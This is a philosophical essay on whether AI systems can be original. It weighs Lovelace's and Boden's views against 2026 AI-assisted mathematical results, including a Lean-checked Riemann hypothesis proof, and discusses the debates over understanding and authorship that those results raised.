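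In 2014 no story generator could pass. Current language models can write the story about the cat in seconds, and *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) describes doing as well as an average person on such constraints as compelling evidence of intelligence. This is good evidence of competence but weaker evidence of originality, because the evaluator comes up with most of the ideas. Lovelace never denied that a machine could carry out an elaborate order, though she assumed somebody would have to know how to do it.

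### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Riedl deliberately did not make the quality of the result part of his test. Margaret Boden held that a creative idea must be new, surprising and valuable, and in her book *The Creative Mind* she distinguished three ways of having one.

Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a poet first compares a friend to a winter's day. Exploratory creativity means finding something new that existing rules allow, such as a sonata in a traditional form. Transformational creativity means changing the rules to allow ideas that were impossible before. For example, some nineteenth-century geometers dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found geometries in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees.

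In Boden's scheme, AlphaGo's move 37 was exploratory because the rules of Go allowed it. Human masters are creative at Go in the same way, so the move's legality is no reason to dismiss it. Someone who thinks that following rules can never be original would accept only transformation, which few people ever achieve.

Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. A child who works out for herself that there is no largest number has had an idea that is new to her but not to history. For machines, historical novelty is easier to establish than personal novelty, because a model's training data may include anything that is already known.

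### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid, suitably scaled, gives slightly more than n pairs when n is large, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), this was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

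The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send each point of a space to another point using formulas built from adding and multiplying. The conjecture held that if such a map stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map will undo it. By July 2026, people using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample in three dimensions. Anybody can check such a counterexample by calculating the stretching and then finding two points that land in the same place, since no map can send one point back to both. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, wrote that month in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found through brute force.

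These results count against the view that a language model only repeats its training text. That text contained Erdős's conjecture and the opinions of many experts who believed it, yet the model disproved the conjecture. In Boden's terms, both results are at least exploratory, because the points and polynomials were always available to anyone who looked in the right place. A defender of Lovelace can reply that Erdős and others had already defined the problems and indicated where to look.

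### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true count is 78,498. The error of 130 is well below 1,000, the square root of a million. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes below x never grows much faster than the square root of x.

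On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate check of some 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results found no errors.

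*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of a statement in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had prepared for the Riemann Hypothesis since he was a student. He saw that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and he led Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

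He gives one example of what Claude contributed. In 1969 the mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. His method constructs a function that equals zero many times over at each point one wants to count. A function can do this only so often, so there cannot be too many points. One detects the repeated zeros by differentiating, but nobody had a good equivalent of differentiation for whole numbers. Ideas from the easier version led Alpöge and Claude to try to get the same effect from a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested using √X links for the numbers up to X, which means 1,000 links for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge thought this would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He also admitted that he had little mastery of the area of mathematics that the last part of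 the proof depends on.

### The case that the machine originated it

It was Riemann who anticipated this truth. He called it very probable and put aside the search for a proof after a few brief attempts. But a long proof also requires many smaller anticipations, because the prover must guess which intermediate statements are true and useful before proving them. Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain was such a guess, and the ability to make such guesses is very close to the power that Lovelace said the engine lacked.

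Failed guesses are also evidence for this, because a machine that only followed a known procedure would not need to make them. In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points, called zeros, where a certain function equals zero. The model failed, but it made unexpected progress on a related problem, raising the share of zeros proven to lie where Riemann expected from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American reported that it tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 subordinate copies of itself check them, while the people in charge did little except encourage it.

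The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a better candidate for transformation. The conjecture is that, for a certain family of puzzles, finding even a rough approximation to the best solution is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. OpenAI released the proof in October 2026 among hundreds of other results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years. She wrote that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", a way of writing out a solution so that a few spot checks will reveal mistakes. It was neither of the codes that specialists normally use, and she called it "alien craziness".

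In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said he was fairly sure that to prove the Riemann hypothesis, people would have to create a new type of mathematics or connect two areas that nobody had connected. If he was right, any proof must involve either transformation or an important combination. This is a better standard than one invented afterwards because he said it before anyone had a proof to defend.

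### The case that it did not

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that AI could not have solved the hypothesis alone. He credits the result to months of guidance from a brilliant mathematician, and to Lean and its library, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics written by hundreds or thousands of people over several years. He adds that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in the proof, and he compares the result with Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which he considers brute force.

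Marcus is right about Alpöge. James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal for his work on number theory, saw no way for the August approaches to reach the hypothesis itself, and three months later a person chose an approach that did. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because "brute force" poorly describes a single suggestion that astonished an expert. Marcus was also writing two days after the release. Williams, writing on 24 November, thought the proof was too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere.

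AI also supplied part of what Alpöge started from. The timeline in his statement begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by then or soon after, AI had also proved a weaker form of the hypothesis. So it is too simple to say that people supplied the ideas and the machine did the labour. Some of that year's results also did not need a guide like Alpöge. Torres (2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, according to which most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

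The argument from training text is broader. Torres also reports a number theorist's remark that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, so a sceptic could say that the machine only put together other people's thinking. Turing's reply about teachers applies here too, since Stepanov and Alpöge also learned from other people's work. We would give full credit to a person who connected fifty years of number theory in a new way.

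The sceptic's strongest argument is that people chose the problems. Riemann and Erdős asked the questions, and generations of mathematicians decided which ones mattered. A student who solves a problem set by her supervisor gets credit for the solution but not for seeing that the question was worth asking. The same division seems fair to Claude. The results of 2026 show machines finding proofs, counterexamples and intermediate ideas that no person had found. They provide much less evidence that machines can pose a question that reorganizes a field, as Riemann did.

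### Solving as a proxy for understanding

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration on 11 September 2026 that he had signed with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and mathematicians would then discuss and simplify it for years until it could go into a textbook. The medallists feared that companies would damage this process by rapidly producing true-or-false verdicts without proper explanations.

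The medallists' complaint has the same structure as the worry about potemkin understanding. A person who finds a proof normally understands it, so the proof is good evidence of understanding. A machine may find a proof without understanding it. However, the medallists were mainly concerned with whether the mathematical community understands the proof, and a machine might understand a proof that no person does.

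Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before, as when mathematicians accepted proofs by computer. Nguyen shows that people have long relied on proofs no individual can absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, a great human achievement that takes up thousands of pages. That doesn't answer the medallists, since somebody understood each part of the classification when it was new. By contrast, Aaronson wrote in October that people had understood almost none of OpenAI's new proofs.

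Work on understanding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has begun. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that reduces the proof to thirteen statements he had not yet proved in readable form. By 25 November there was also a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, so most of the original 17 million were not essential to the argument. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will take years.

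### Who counts as the author

Mathematicians disagree about how to credit such work. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge alone, whereas Rubinstein calls the proof "Alpöge/Claude" and Mowshowitz puts Claude first. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves authorship for humans. OpenAI signs its mathematical papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

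Part of this dispute is about people whose work goes uncredited. The medallists said hurried announcements raise serious questions of attribution and plagiarism, and Moshkovitz found the citations in the Unique Games proof often irrelevant and confusing. If a model absorbs an idea from a paper and doesn't cite it, readers may think the model originated it.

Authorship also involves more than having the idea. An author answers for mistakes and explains the work to others, and institutions have ways to hold a person or a company to these duties. One can therefore deny that Claude is an author and still believe that it worked out how long the chain of theta lifts should be. Boden thought that whether computers are really creative was partly a moral and political question about what standing we want to give them. That describes the dispute over authorship well, but who suggested the length is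 a factual question.

### Whether originality implies understanding

Something can be original without any understanding behind it. Evolution produced eyes and wings, which nobody had thought of, without understanding anything. A program could also write out every possible Lean file in order of length and check each one. It would eventually reach a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if one exists, without understanding prime numbers, just as Block's lookup-table machine could discuss philosophy without understanding it.

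No real machine could find the proof this way, though. Suppose that each line of the 76,000-line version involves only ten bits of choice, the equivalent of picking one option out of about a thousand. The number of possible files of that length is

2^760,000 ≈ 10^229,000.

Discarding invalid lines along the way would shorten the search, but most valid steps lead nowhere useful, so Claude must have had some way to tell promising steps from the rest. This is strong evidence of understanding in the sense of competence, at least in mathematics. It also avoids a weakness of the imitation game, because slang and a shy manner don't affect whether Lean accepts a proof. But Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

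Originality bears less directly on whether a machine's symbols are about anything. Mathematics is a favourable case for the machine because people have no physical contact with numbers either, so a system that tracks how numbers are related isn't missing the kind of contact that understanding tea or hamburgers would require. But the man in Searle's Chinese room could write out a proof about prime numbers without knowing what a prime number was.

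But originality rules out one explanation of where the understanding is, that it belongs to the people who supplied the idea. Block could say that his machine's intelligence belonged to the programmers who filled the tape, and Lovelace could say that the engine made available what people already knew. Alpöge credits the length of the chain of theta lifts to Claude, so Claude was not passing on an idea he had given it. Either something in Claude understood why that length was worth trying, or Claude produced a good mathematical idea before anyone understood it.
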